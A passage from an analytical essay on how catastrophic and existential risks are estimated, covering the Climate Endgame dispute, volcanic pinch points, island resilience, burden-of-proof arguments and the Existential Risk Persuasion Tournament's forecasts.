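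The main new evidence in "Climate Endgame" is a pair of maps. The first uses climate models to show where the average annual temperature would exceed 29°C in about 2070. Such places now cover 0.8 per cent of the world's land and hold about 30 million people. In the scenario used, about 2 billion people would live in them. The second map lays these areas over an index of how unstable states are today, and marks the capitals of countries with nuclear weapons and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. The hottest areas overlap strikingly with the least stable states.

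The maps show that a hazard and a vulnerability will probably coincide, but they don't show how often extreme heat makes an unstable state fail. Kemp and colleagues call the index a rough proxy, since it measures only present instability. They do have numbers for some other links. For example, the chance that the top four maize-producing regions lose more than 10 per cent of their production in a given year is 7 per cent at 2°C of warming and 86 per cent at 4°C. They have no such figures for the steps from a lost harvest to a failed state or from a failed state to a war. They admit that the risk is difficult to quantify, and much of the paper is a research agenda for studying it.

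Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that researchers should study catastrophic outcomes but thought the scenario behind the maps was implausible. That scenario assumes that the world has no climate policy and still relies heavily on coal in 2100. They considered 2.1 to 3.5°C a more plausible range for high-end warming by 2100, and cited projections that warming in this range would cost about 2 to 15 per cent of world output.

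The criticism of the scenario's emissions has merit, but the scenario may be wrong mainly about when the warming arrives. The maps assume 2.8°C of warming in about 2070, while current policies would lead to the same warming by the end of the century, according to the UN Environment Programme's 2025 report. Thirty more years to adapt would matter a great deal, though, and the figure of 2 billion also depends on the scenario's population growth.

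Kemp, Xu and colleagues' main answer in *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022) is that catastrophe and high warming are different things. The risk depends on emissions, how the Earth system responds to them, what the impacts are, how fragile societies are and how people react, and disaster could arise in any of these five layers. Even if each layer independently has a 99 per cent chance of turning out well, the chance of a catastrophe in at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent.

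This is Manheim's formula again, which assumes that trouble in any one layer is enough to cause a catastrophe. But high emissions harm nobody unless they lead to damaging impacts, and a fragile society may survive if nothing strikes it. If a catastrophe needed all five layers to go wrong, the same 1 per cent chances would give a much lower probability.

| What a catastrophe requires | If the layers are independent | If the layers only ever go wrong together |
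|---|---|---|
| Any one layer going wrong | 4.9 per cent | 1 per cent |
| All five going wrong | 1 in 10 billion | 1 per cent |

The truth presumably lies somewhere between the two rows. Kemp and colleagues add that the layers are not independent, and imply that this strengthens their case. It does if trouble in one layer raises the chance of trouble in another above 1 per cent. If each layer's chance stays at 1 per cent, a tendency for layers to go wrong together lowers the overall chance of trouble. They offered the calculation only as an illustration, and it is a toy model like those in the simple approach, since the 99 per cent figure is assumed.

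The two sides also disagreed about whether researchers neglect the worst cases. Burgess and colleagues counted mentions of emissions scenarios in recent Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports on climate impacts, and found that about half were of the most extreme scenarios. Kemp and colleagues relied on studies that searched for mentions of temperatures and found too little about warming of 3°C or more. Both counts can be correct, because a paper may use an extreme scenario to study wheat yields without mentioning cascades. A review cited in *Climate Endgame* provides a better measure of the gap. It found that only 189 of 2,143 papers on health and climate change (9 per cent) had a dedicated discussion of extreme health effects or systemic risk.

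Some of the criticism is about the effects of publishing such work, which is a separate question from how likely a catastrophe is. Burgess and colleagues point out that mistaken forecasts of overpopulation contributed to forced sterilisation. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, fear that readers will lose hope and do nothing. Kemp and colleagues reply that research on nuclear winter helped the cause of disarmament.

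### Moderate eruptions near pinch points

In *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021) argue that smaller eruptions deserve attention as well as the largest ones, because people have concentrated shipping lanes, air routes and undersea cables in a few places near active volcanoes. Volcanologists who study global catastrophes usually look at the largest eruptions.

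The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo, in the Philippines, was the second-largest of the twentieth century and cost about $374 million. The 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull, in Iceland, was a hundred times smaller, but its ash closed European airspace and cost the world economy about $5 billion, which is 13 times as much, or about eight times after adjusting for inflation.

Mani and colleagues then looked for other places where a moderate eruption could do this, and found seven "pinch points": Taiwan, the Chinese–Korean border, the Luzon Strait, the Strait of Malacca, the Mediterranean, the North Atlantic and the Pacific Northwest. They traced what would fail at each. Near Taipei, ash could close the port and cut power to the company that makes over 90 per cent of the most advanced computer chips, which would leave carmakers and electronics firms around the world short of chips. At least 17 cables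 cross the Luzon Strait. In 2006, an earthquake caused underwater landslides that cut nine cables. Hong Kong lost up to 80 per cent of its communications capacity, and 11 ships needed 49 days to finish the repairs.

They put the links in an event tree, the tool Rasmussen's team used for reactors, but assign no probabilities to the branches. They do cite estimates of the losses, including one that the world could lose up to $7.63 trillion of output over five years if a large eruption of Mount Rainier, near Seattle, closed airspace across the northern United States and parts of Canada.

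World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so that sum is less than 2 per cent of the total over those five years. Mani and colleagues call such events global catastrophic risks, but they define the term loosely, to cover any serious damage to human welfare on a global scale. They do not show that a moderate eruption could kill a large share of humanity. Money is also a poor measure of harm here, since Pinatubo killed hundreds of people while the Icelandic eruption mostly stranded travellers. The paper does make a good case that location can matter more than size, and governments can use it to decide where to look.

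### Islands that depend on imported fuel

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson asked which island nations could feed their people and keep an industrial society going if a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption blocked out much of the sunlight. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review that Boyd co-wrote, reports that Australia, New Zealand and Iceland came out best. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands grow far more food than they need but lack the industry to manage without trade. Indonesia might suffer political instability.

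New Zealand depends on road transport and imported fuel, as Belfield pointed out, so it could grow enough food and still be unable to get it to its cities. The weakness is the link between food production and transport, which both work well as long as fuel tankers keep arriving. Jehn and colleagues mention fuel stockpiles, rationing and biodiesel as possible remedies.

Simple calculations can then estimate the effects of a disruption. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* models how much of its own food a median-sized city could grow inside and just outside its boundaries, on the deliberately harsh assumption that no fuel arrives. It uses estimates of how much New Zealand's yields would fall in a severe nuclear winter. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines which crops New Zealand should grow in those conditions,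 and recommends that the government identify everything the country's farms import, including seeds, pesticides and some fertilisers. So nobody has finished mapping the dependencies, even for New Zealand, the country these researchers have studied most.

Jehn and colleagues extended the question to the whole world and reviewed 152 documents on resilience to sunlight loss, infrastructure failure and pandemics. They counted how often the literature named each country as resilient or vulnerable, and added their own inferences. Australia did best, but they found no place resilient to everything. The qualities that help against one disaster often hurt in another. A remote island can close its borders to a disease, but it may run out of medicines. Advanced technology helps a country prevent a collapse but makes a collapse harder to live through. They warn against reading the count as a ranking,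 and the count partly reflects which countries researchers chose to write about.

The finding about New Zealand's fuel is conditional on trade stopping. It doesn't include an estimate of how likely that is, so it is much easier to defend than a claim about the total risk.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Scenario exercises extend this conditional reasoning to political questions, where less can be checked. Futerman was using ParEvo for the storylines about geoengineering. In this method, experts build on one another's contributions. Other exercises are games, such as Intelligence Rising, in which players act out how advanced AI and international tension might affect each other.

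Futerman hopes such stories will give "a little bit of a map" of what could happen and reveal failures that different systems of governance have in common. If an agreement breaks down in many storylines because one government can leave without notice, its drafters have a reason to change the withdrawal terms, even without knowing which shock is coming.

If a failure turns up in eight storylines out of ten, that does not mean it has an 80 per cent chance of happening. The experts chose what to write, and they may share the same blind spots or remember the same recent crisis. A vivid story can also make an event seem more likely than it is. Scenarios are good evidence that a plan has a gap, but weak evidence that it has none.

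*Climate Endgame* proposes a stricter version: researchers would run standard catastrophic scenarios through existing computer models to see where shortages appear. They would then at least have to estimate how strong the causal links are.

### What complexity adds to a simpler account

The commenter who urged Futerman to make the programme testable also objected, more bluntly, that calling for "systems thinking" risks being an unfalsifiable way to win applause, because nobody would claim that complex phenomena need no complex analysis. The commenter asked for a model from complexity science that explains something otherwise unexplained, or that outperforms another model on some relevant feature. Someone else replied that the two camps see the world differently, and that attempts to put the unpredictable into predictable terms had not worked. This is a weak defence, since the finding about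 New Zealand's fuel was easy to state in plain terms.

The theory has to be tested on smaller events, because the absence of a global collapse so far cannot test it. Halstead asked why weather disasters had not set off global cascades in 1980 or the 1920s, when people were poorer and less able to adapt. Futerman answered that if such a cascade had a 5 per cent chance of happening in a century, nobody should expect to have seen one, because the highly globalised economy is less than a century old. The arithmetic is right. Over 50 years the chance would be about 2.5 per cent, so someone who believes in the danger and someone who doesn't would both expect to have seen no cascade.

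Pandemics offer the best test so far. Before Covid-19, the Global Health Security Index scored countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. These scores predicted excess deaths fairly well, especially in countries that are not islands. Islands generally had lower scores, yet according to Jehn and colleagues they suffered about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not in other countries. Closing borders seems to have worked only where exposure was already low, which could not have been learned from a list of each country's capabilities. Researchers had long expected islands to have some protection against disease, so this was not just an explanation after the fact. The evidence is still only a correlation, and because freight kept arriving throughout, we can learn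 little from it about how islands would cope without trade.

The volcano work passes a weaker version of the test. Pinatubo was the larger eruption but Eyjafjallajökull cost more, and the pinch-point account explains why. The account also fits the later eruption of Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai in 2022, which was the most intense that modern instruments have recorded. It was far from critical infrastructure and had little effect on the wider world. But three eruptions are a small sample, and the 2022 eruption may also have had little effect because much of its ash went into the sea.

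*Climate Endgame* does not yet meet the test. Kemp and colleagues' diagram of a global cascade does not show how strong each effect is, and they have not compared its predictions with those of a damage model. Manheim's hypothesis also will not meet the test until someone measures fragility over time in at least one critical system.

Futerman found that geoengineering would probably make the effects of a nuclear war slightly milder if the war filled the upper atmosphere with soot and also ended the geoengineering programme. The abrupt warming from ending the programme would presumably offset some of the cooling from the nuclear winter. This result goes against the usual expectation that the two harms would add together.

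## Who carries the burden of proof

Futerman's result about geoengineering and nuclear war is partly a negative claim, because it implies that one danger probably does not make another worse. Futerman usually distrusts negative claims about existential risk. In the discussion of *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, Futerman told Halstead that they carry a heavier burden of evidence than "positive statements of a certain flavour", meaning statements that something could plausibly happen. If so, Halstead needs more evidence to dismiss climate change as an existential risk than Futerman needs to worry about it.

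Futerman gives two main reasons. The first is that the evidence used to dismiss a risk often, and perhaps always, leaves out something important about the system. The second comes from the philosopher Adrian Currie, who argues that researchers in this field do not yet know which questions to ask and should therefore favour exploration. Futerman infers that people are probably wrong about existential risk in ways that nobody yet understands. That is a good reason to keep studying a cause that looks harmless, but a weaker reason to think it is dangerous, because unknown mistakes can also make risks look too large. The exception is when an estimate is already so low that it has little room to fall.

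Futerman also finds that lowering an estimate takes much more evidence than noticing a new contributor to risk, perhaps because Futerman's estimates start low. Some of this difference comes from thinking in percentage points. Suppose someone gives a danger a 1 per cent chance of being real, then finds evidence that shifts the odds tenfold. The probability rises to about 9 per cent if the evidence points towards danger and falls to 0.1 per cent if it points the other way. The fall looks trivial beside the rise because it is less than one percentage point, even though the evidence is equally strong.

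Confident dismissals of catastrophe have been wrong, and so have predictions of it. Anders Sandberg recounts in *Don't Worry* that in 1940, five years before the first atomic bomb exploded, *Scientific American* ran an article titled "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen" about the fear that uranium experiments might blow up New York. In the 1960s and 1970s, many serious people wrongly expected overpopulation to cause a catastrophe soon. Without a count of how often each kind of claim fails, these examples do little to show who should carry the burden of proof.

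### Possible, likely enough, or likelier than something else

Whether the asymmetry holds depends on the kind of claim. "Climate change could contribute to human extinction" is a claim about possibility. "Climate change adds at least 1 in 1,000 to the risk this century" is a claim about the size of the risk, and "AI is a bigger risk than climate change" is a comparison.

The burden of proof is strongly asymmetric for claims about possibility, mostly for logical reasons. Someone who claims that an event is possible needs to show only one way it could happen, while someone who denies it must rule out every way. Precedents greatly strengthen the case for possibility. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, cites past cataclysms that might wipe out humans if they happened now, and concludes that nobody can rule extinction out. A denial can still succeed if there is a physical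 limit. In *Climate change and longtermism*, Halstead notes that some studies assume 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes of carbon remain in fossil fuels, while estimates of the recoverable amount range from 1 to 3 trillion. Anyone who accepts those estimates can dismiss every scenario that needs 5 trillion tonnes without examining each one.

The asymmetry in the burden of proof largely disappears when the claim is about how likely a catastrophe is, rather than whether it is possible. Someone who is 30 per cent confident that the risk is above 1 in 1,000 has to be 70 per cent confident that it is not, so the same evidence bears on both statements. People can easily move from claiming that a catastrophe is possible to claiming that it has a particular probability without noticing. The environmental writer Mark Lynas has estimated a 30 to 40 per cent chance that civilisation would collapse at 3°C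 of warming. Damage models that leave out war cannot refute this figure, but they cannot refute 3 per cent or 0.3 per cent either, so the lack of a refutation does not support any of the three. Some asymmetry returns at very low probabilities, because a claim that a risk is below one in a million needs an argument with almost no chance of being unsound.

A claim that one risk is bigger than another also plays down the smaller one. If someone says that AI is a bigger risk than climate change, a rule that makes risks harder to dismiss applies to what they say about climate change.

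Futerman's phrase "a certain flavour" suggests that the asymmetry was meant to apply only to claims about whether a risk is possible. Yet Futerman uses it against Halstead's estimate, which is a claim about how large the risk is. Futerman can reasonably say that Halstead is too confident in that estimate, but the asymmetry gives no reason to prefer any particular higher estimate.

### What counts as possible

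The philosopher Gregor Betz has tried to say when scientists may assert that something is possible. As Judith Curry (2019) explains, Betz calls an event possible if it is consistent with the relevant background knowledge. A possibility is verified if someone has shown this consistency, and unverified if someone has described it but nobody has shown it to be possible or impossible.

Most of the cascades in this dispute are unverified. To verify a cascade, someone has to show that its steps could happen together as well as individually, because two statements can each fit what people know and still contradict one another. Taken separately, a famine could leave a government too weak to control its own territory, and the same government could fight a long foreign war the following year. It is much less clear that the government could fight that war after a famine had weakened it so badly.

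Betz has described two policies for handling such scenarios. Scientists can count a scenario as possible only once they have positively shown that it is, but then they may miss the worst one. Or they can count every scenario as possible until someone shows that it is not, which rules out very little. Halstead's request for a worked-out cascade is close to the strict policy, and Futerman's position is closer to the permissive one. Betz later decided that nobody has to choose, since policymakers can use both kinds of possibility as long as scientists label them. This seems right, and the labeling would take little work, since a diagram of a global cascade would only have to mark which arrows someone has demonstrated.

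Betz accepts an odd consequence of the definition. The less people know about a system, the more events are possible, because more events are consistent with their knowledge. A long list of possible catastrophes may therefore reflect how little people understand the system rather than how dangerous it is.

Philosophers also disagree about whether climate models can support anything stronger than possibilities. Betz suspects that if analysts varied their priors systematically, the resulting probabilities would range from 0 to 1. Corey Dethier (2023), in *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models*, points out that climate scientists regularly derive probability distributions from groups of models, which makes no sense if the models contain no information about probability. Katzav (2025), in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, defends the possibilist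 interpretation against Dethier, but would rank some possibilities by how remote they are. This restores some of the information about likelihood that Betz gave up. Planners can hardly do without a ranking, because a bare list of possibilities gives them no reason to prioritize failed harvests over an alien invasion.

### How the cost of a mistake raises the bar

The philosopher Richard Rudner made an argument in 1953 that defends Futerman's asymmetry better and extends to claims about levels. He argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis conclusively, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk. Rudner's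 drug example suits Futerman's purpose well because it is a negative claim about a deadly hazard.

The idea is easy to put into numbers. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe, *M* the cost of wrongly calling it safe, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Calling it safe has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *M* < (1 − *p*) × *F*, or in other words when *p* < *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed catastrophe is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, people should be at least 90 per cent sure that something is safe before they call it safe. If a missed catastrophe is 999 times as bad, that threshold rises to 99.9 per cent.

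But the costs don't change *p*. Someone who thinks the probability is 1 in 500 should refuse to call the danger safe in the second case, but should still expect nothing to happen. The rule also fails if *M* is large enough. Someone who counts the loss of every future generation might set *M* at ten billion times *F*, and could then call almost nothing safe. And *F* is not zero, since governments have sterilised people out of fear of overpopulation.

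Rudner's best-known critic, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses, and let decision-makers judge how bad each kind of error would be. A government, an insurer and a charity may all use the same estimate but need different standards of proof. Rudner had anticipated this reply and thought it failed, because a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the claim that the probability is that number.

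Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 with a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Groups of pathologists had looked at the same slides of rat liver and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours risks needless regulation, while leaving them out risks letting people get cancer. Choices like this affect the data before anyone calculates a probability. Halstead made a similar choice when he set the contribution of rivalry between the United States and China to zero. Douglas also limits the argument by saying that the consequences of a mistake can affect how much evidence a scientist asks for but cannot themselves count as evidence.

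Betz answered in 2013 that scientists can avoid most of these choices by hedging, for example by giving a range or stating which assumptions a result depends on. Futerman's own range for climate change is an honest hedge of this kind, but its top, 2 percentage points, is more than 200 times its bottom, so it doesn't help a funder much. Even so, Jeffrey's advice seems to fit this dispute best. Halstead and Futerman could each give a range and let others judge whether the risk is small enough to ignore.

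In *Worst-Case Thinking*, which is mainly about terrorism, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues instead that whoever proposes a change should have to justify it over the status quo. He also argues that dwelling on worst cases gives rare events more credence than they deserve. His rule about the burden of proof is easy to apply to a new airport search but harder to apply to climate change, where both sides can claim to defend the status quo because continuing present policy means changing the atmosphere.

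### Whether the reasoning proves too much

Halstead's main objection is that Futerman's standard would also apply to ordinary policy failures, such as mispriced water. He argued that if each mattered as much as Futerman thinks climate change might, doom would be almost certain.

Halstead named 11 such problems and considered contributions of between 0.01 and 1 percentage point from each. With climate change as the twelfth, the total is about 0.1 per cent at the low end and 11 per cent at the high end. It would take about 300 problems at 1 point each to reach a 95 per cent chance of doom. So the objection has some force against high estimates, especially if the list is long, and almost none against low ones.

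Adding the contributions also assumes that they are separate, which Futerman denies. Suppose that Futerman's imagined collapse, which needs a pandemic, transport cuts and climate damage to harvests all at once, has a 1 per cent chance. Preventing any one of the three would prevent the collapse, so each contributes a full percentage point, but the total risk is still 1 per cent, not 3. This answers Halstead's arithmetic, but it makes climate change less special, because a government could remove the risk by fixing whichever of the three was cheapest to fix.

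Halstead's comparison is also weak because two problems that do the same damage on average can differ in how likely they are to start a cascade. Housing regulation does roughly the same damage every year, whereas a single hot year can ruin harvests in several large farming regions at once.

### Fifty quiet years

The other half of the objection is that past weather disasters should already have caused a global collapse. Futerman answers that the record is too short, which works for a risk of 5 per cent a century but not for much higher risks. The last column of the table is for someone who initially thought the stated risk and no risk at all were equally likely.

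| Supposed risk of a global cascade | Chance of 50 years without one | Confidence in that risk after 50 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent a century | 97 per cent | 49 per cent |
| 50 per cent a century | 71 per cent | 41 per cent |
| 1 per cent a year | 61 per cent | 38 per cent |
| 5 per cent a year | 8 per cent | 7 per cent |

The record is strong evidence against the view that one bad summer would be enough to cause collapse. But it is almost no evidence against a risk of 5 per cent a century, because rejecting that figure by the usual statistical standard would take about 5,800 years without a collapse. Futerman's highest figure for climate change is even lower, so Halstead cannot use the record against Futerman's view.

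Counting disasters instead of years does not lower the upper limit on the annual risk of collapse. Suppose there were 500 large weather disasters in those 50 years and none of them led to a collapse. By the rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby used for laboratories, the chance per disaster could still be as high as 3 in 500, or 0.6 per cent. At ten disasters a year, that is about 6 per cent a year, the same limit the rule gives for 50 years without a collapse.

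Survival is poor evidence about the risk of extinction, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave in the collider case. It is better evidence about the risk of collapse, because a collapse would leave survivors to observe it. Smaller cascades are more useful still, because they happen often enough to study. For example, researchers can investigate why the 2008 financial crisis stopped after spreading through much of the world economy.

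### Precedents

Futerman thinks that imperfect precedents have some value when evidence is scarce, and cites the many societies whose collapse climate change helped to bring about. Halstead accepts that climate change contributed to these collapses, but doubts that they say much about the future. They were local, and most followed cooling rather than warming. They usually happened because harvests failed, at a time when more than 90 per cent of people worked in farming. He adds that the link between climate and turmoil had broken down by the Industrial Revolution. This is his best point, because it is what we would expect if wealth and technology protect societies. Futerman replies that a connected world economy has weaknesses that older societies did not, such as the chance of several major farming regions failing together.

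A list of collapses also leaves out the societies that survived the same weather. If drought came before 8 out of 10 collapses, but also before 80 out of 100 periods in which nothing collapsed, then collapse was no more likely after a drought than at other times. Futerman's precedents therefore show that climate change can contribute to a collapse, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it does.

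The dispute over mass extinctions is similar. Futerman cites research, mostly on sea animals, that links large temperature changes to high extinction rates. Halstead replies that climate change has not been associated with higher species loss over the last 160 million years. He considers the worst mass extinction, at the end of the Permian period, unusual because volcanic eruptions broke through salt deposits and released gases that killed life on land. He also estimates that temperatures then were about 17°C above the pre-industrial level, compared with the roughly 2.5°C he now expects. Futerman objects that Halstead's claim about the last 160 million years relies heavily on one study of plants, and Halstead says he used several.

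Sea animals and plants are not much like humans, who store food, move around and depend on trade. The evidence is also mostly about whether a hotter climate could kill a species directly. Halstead notes that people already live with average temperatures of about 10°C in Britain and 25°C in South Asia, and Futerman doesn't expect heat alone to kill everyone.

The fall in deaths from weather disasters is about as consistent with Manheim's picture of a fragile world as with growing resilience, so it does not settle the question either. Halstead, however, calls it "pretty strong evidence" of growing resilience.

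Halstead and Futerman both apply their objections unevenly. Futerman says the global economy is too new for the quiet decades of the twentieth century to be strong evidence, but the ancient societies used to support Futerman's side resemble that economy even less. Halstead says those societies were too different from ours, but is then reassured that humans have survived 300,000 years of changing climate, nearly all of it as hunter-gatherers.

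### Whether climate change faces a higher bar

Futerman also accuses Halstead of a double standard. Halstead seems willing to rely on speculative evidence about AI and engineered pandemics, including long-range forecasts by people with no track record over such periods, but wants detailed pathways for climate change. Futerman is somewhat sceptical of such forecasts, but points out that skilled forecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that climate change would be a necessary part of the cause of human extinction by 2100. Anyone who accepts these forecasters' figures for AI should have a reason for rejecting their figure for climate change.

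Halstead replied that he applies the same standard to each risk and gets different results. He needed only a little reading to see how biotechnology could cause a catastrophe, but still does not see how climate change could after years of it. He also asked why AI and biological weapons would not set off cascades too. If they would, taking cascades seriously raises every estimate and may not change the ranking. This challenge is fair, but the ranking stays the same only if cascades raise each estimate by a similar proportion. Cascades would probably matter most for climate change, which has the smallest direct risk.

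Ben Garfinkel offers a different explanation in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*. Suppose a few dangers each seem at first to have a 10 per cent chance of being a major threat to survival. Researchers will probably find that any given one is not, but only if they can study it. Garfinkel compares this to two slot machines, each with a 10 per cent chance of being the kind that pays. A player can look up the model number of one, but the other has no markings. The player will probably learn that the first doesn't pay, and should then prefer the second, which still has its 10 per cent chance.

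On this account, a reasonable person can apply the same standard to AI and climate change and end up more worried about AI simply because climate change is easier to study. Garfinkel accepts that such a person will probably look too worried in hindsight. Garfinkel was writing in 2022, when the evidence about AI was mostly abstract arguments, rough analogies and the behaviour of much simpler systems, so the gap in evidence between the two risks is narrower now.

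The argument depends heavily on the starting estimate of 10 per cent. One commenter thought that closer study would put the risk at 1 per cent or less for about 99 in 100 such worries. Even if the remaining one were certain to kill everyone, the right starting estimate would be only about 2 per cent. Garfinkel replied that 10 per cent is meant for the most plausible worries, and that the estimate for something like the collapse of honeybee populations should start below 1 per cent.

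Rough estimates also cause a problem that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Suppose six hazards each have a true risk of 1 in 1,000. Researchers know the risk of one exactly, and their estimate for each of the other five is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. There is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of the five estimates is too high. In that case, a poorly understood hazard will top the list at 1 in 100, although it is no more dangerous than the well-understood one. Researchers can correct for this by pulling uncertain estimates towards a sensible prior, but the corrected estimates then depend mostly on that prior.

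According to a summary of the book *More Everything Forever*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has criticised the AI figures more directly. She complains that surveys on AI risk leave "artificial general intelligence" undefined, sample unrepresentative groups and collect ungrounded probabilities, and that the field lacks the consensus and data that climate science has. Her criticism supports Futerman's charge, but it doesn't justify a higher estimate for climate change, because Halstead could remove a double standard just as well by asking for more evidence about AI.

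### Thorstad's default

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025) that claims of high near-term risk from AI and biotechnology are implausible to begin with and that nobody has offered enough evidence for them. He says the same of the "time of perils" hypothesis, according to which existential risk is high now but will soon fall by several orders of magnitude and stay low for a very long time.

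The value of preventing extinction depends heavily on that hypothesis. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent per century for ever, humanity would survive about four more centuries on average, so avoiding one catastrophe would not buy much time. If the risk soon fell to 1 in 100,000 per century, the average would be about 100,000 centuries. Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that even a 1 per cent chance that the hypothesis is true is therefore enough to make preventing extinction much more valuable. His arithmetic is right, since 1 per cent of 100,000 centuries is 1,000 centuries, far more than four.

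Thorstad objects to the 1 per cent. At most 100 incompatible stories about the future can each have a 1 per cent chance, but people can invent any number of them. For example, he would give a probability below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ to a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He concludes that a strong claim about the far future starts with a trivial probability, and that anyone who wants to give it a higher one has to argue for it. He also warns against assigning 1 per cent repeatedly in the same argument. If a case depends on three independent claims and each gets a 1 per cent chance, the chance that all three are true is one in a million.

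Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that the 1 per cent was an illustration for readers with similar priors, and that the carols are not remotely as credible as the time of perils. Another commenter gave a good reason for this: people want to avoid disasters and will probably keep trying to, whereas hardly anyone wants endless carols. So the two philosophers mainly disagree about which priors to start from, and neither can settle that by putting the burden of proof on the other.

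Thorstad's and Futerman's defaults are nearly opposite, but they apply to different claims. Futerman requires little evidence to accept that something could contribute to a catastrophe, while Thorstad requires a lot to give a strong and specific claim a substantial probability. Someone could consistently accept both defaults and would then think that climate cascades are possible but that any particular one is extremely unlikely.

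That still leaves open how likely it is that *some* cascade will happen. If there are 1,000 mutually exclusive routes to collapse and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the total is 1 per cent. If each has a 1 in 10 billion chance, the total is 1 in 10 million. Anyone who defends the higher figure has to give a reason to think the typical route has a chance of about 1 in 100,000, and neither a precedent nor a diagram of the links provides one.

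## How well numbers and judgment have predicted

When neither precedents nor diagrams provide a probability, researchers usually ask knowledgeable people for one. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but the same people also make forecasts about the next few years, and some of those can now be checked.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, ran the largest test of this kind from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, or "superforecasters", who had an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. They answered 172 questions, first alone and then in teams, and could earn money by being accurate and by persuading others.

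The table gives the median chance of each outcome by 2100. Most of the figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion below it. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The last column comes from a separate survey of 912 college graduates.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
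|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20 per cent | 9 per cent | – |
| Extinction from any cause | 6 per cent | 1 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3 per cent | 0.38 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55 per cent | 0.074 per cent | – |

Medians do not show most of the disagreement among participants. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* calculates the annual risk implied by each participant's answer. When these annual risks are converted back to the whole period, the lowest nonzero answer is about 1 in 100 billion, and one participant in twenty gave about 1 in 100,000 or less.

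The groups also ranked the dangers differently from other researchers. The superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. In *The Precipice*, Ord rated engineered pandemics more than 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. That category is broader than extinction, but the difference can hardly explain a reversal of this size. The ranking therefore depended on who made the estimates, although people sometimes defend rough numbers on the grounds that the ranking will hold even if the numbers are wrong.

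Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, though the organisers had hoped that argument would bring them closer together. One participant blamed the format, which relied on written comments, and another recalled forgetting the subject while waiting more than a week for replies. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample, since 42 per cent had attended an effective altruism meetup.

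The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find the questions that divided them. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. They looked for events before 2030 that would most change their minds, but neither side moved far towards the other. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

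### One risk in two wordings

The public's 5 per cent estimate depended heavily on how the institute had asked for it. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of events with known odds, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of human extinction by 2100.

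The median answer for the probability of extinction fell from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million.

titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number comes to mind first. The examples would have pulled answers down, but a request for a percentage may equally pull them up, because people rarely use percentages below 1. The experiment changed the wording and added the examples at the same time, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It does show that at least one of the two medians is wrong by a factor of several hundred, and probably that most respondents had no settled belief for either question to measure.

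An employee of the institute, commenting personally, expected the wording to affect experts less because most had already thought about the subject, and superforecasters less because they are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the survey tested neither group. If different wording lowered the experts' answers by a factor of only 1,000, their 6 per cent would become about 1 in 17,000.

Modesty can also lead people to overestimate a risk. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and is asked for the probability of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Anything below 5 per cent feels overconfident to him, so he says 5 per cent. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Uncertainty is a reason to spread one's guesses widely, and for rare events most of those guesses should be well below 5 per cent.

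### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts working in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Experts and superforecasters both did much better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

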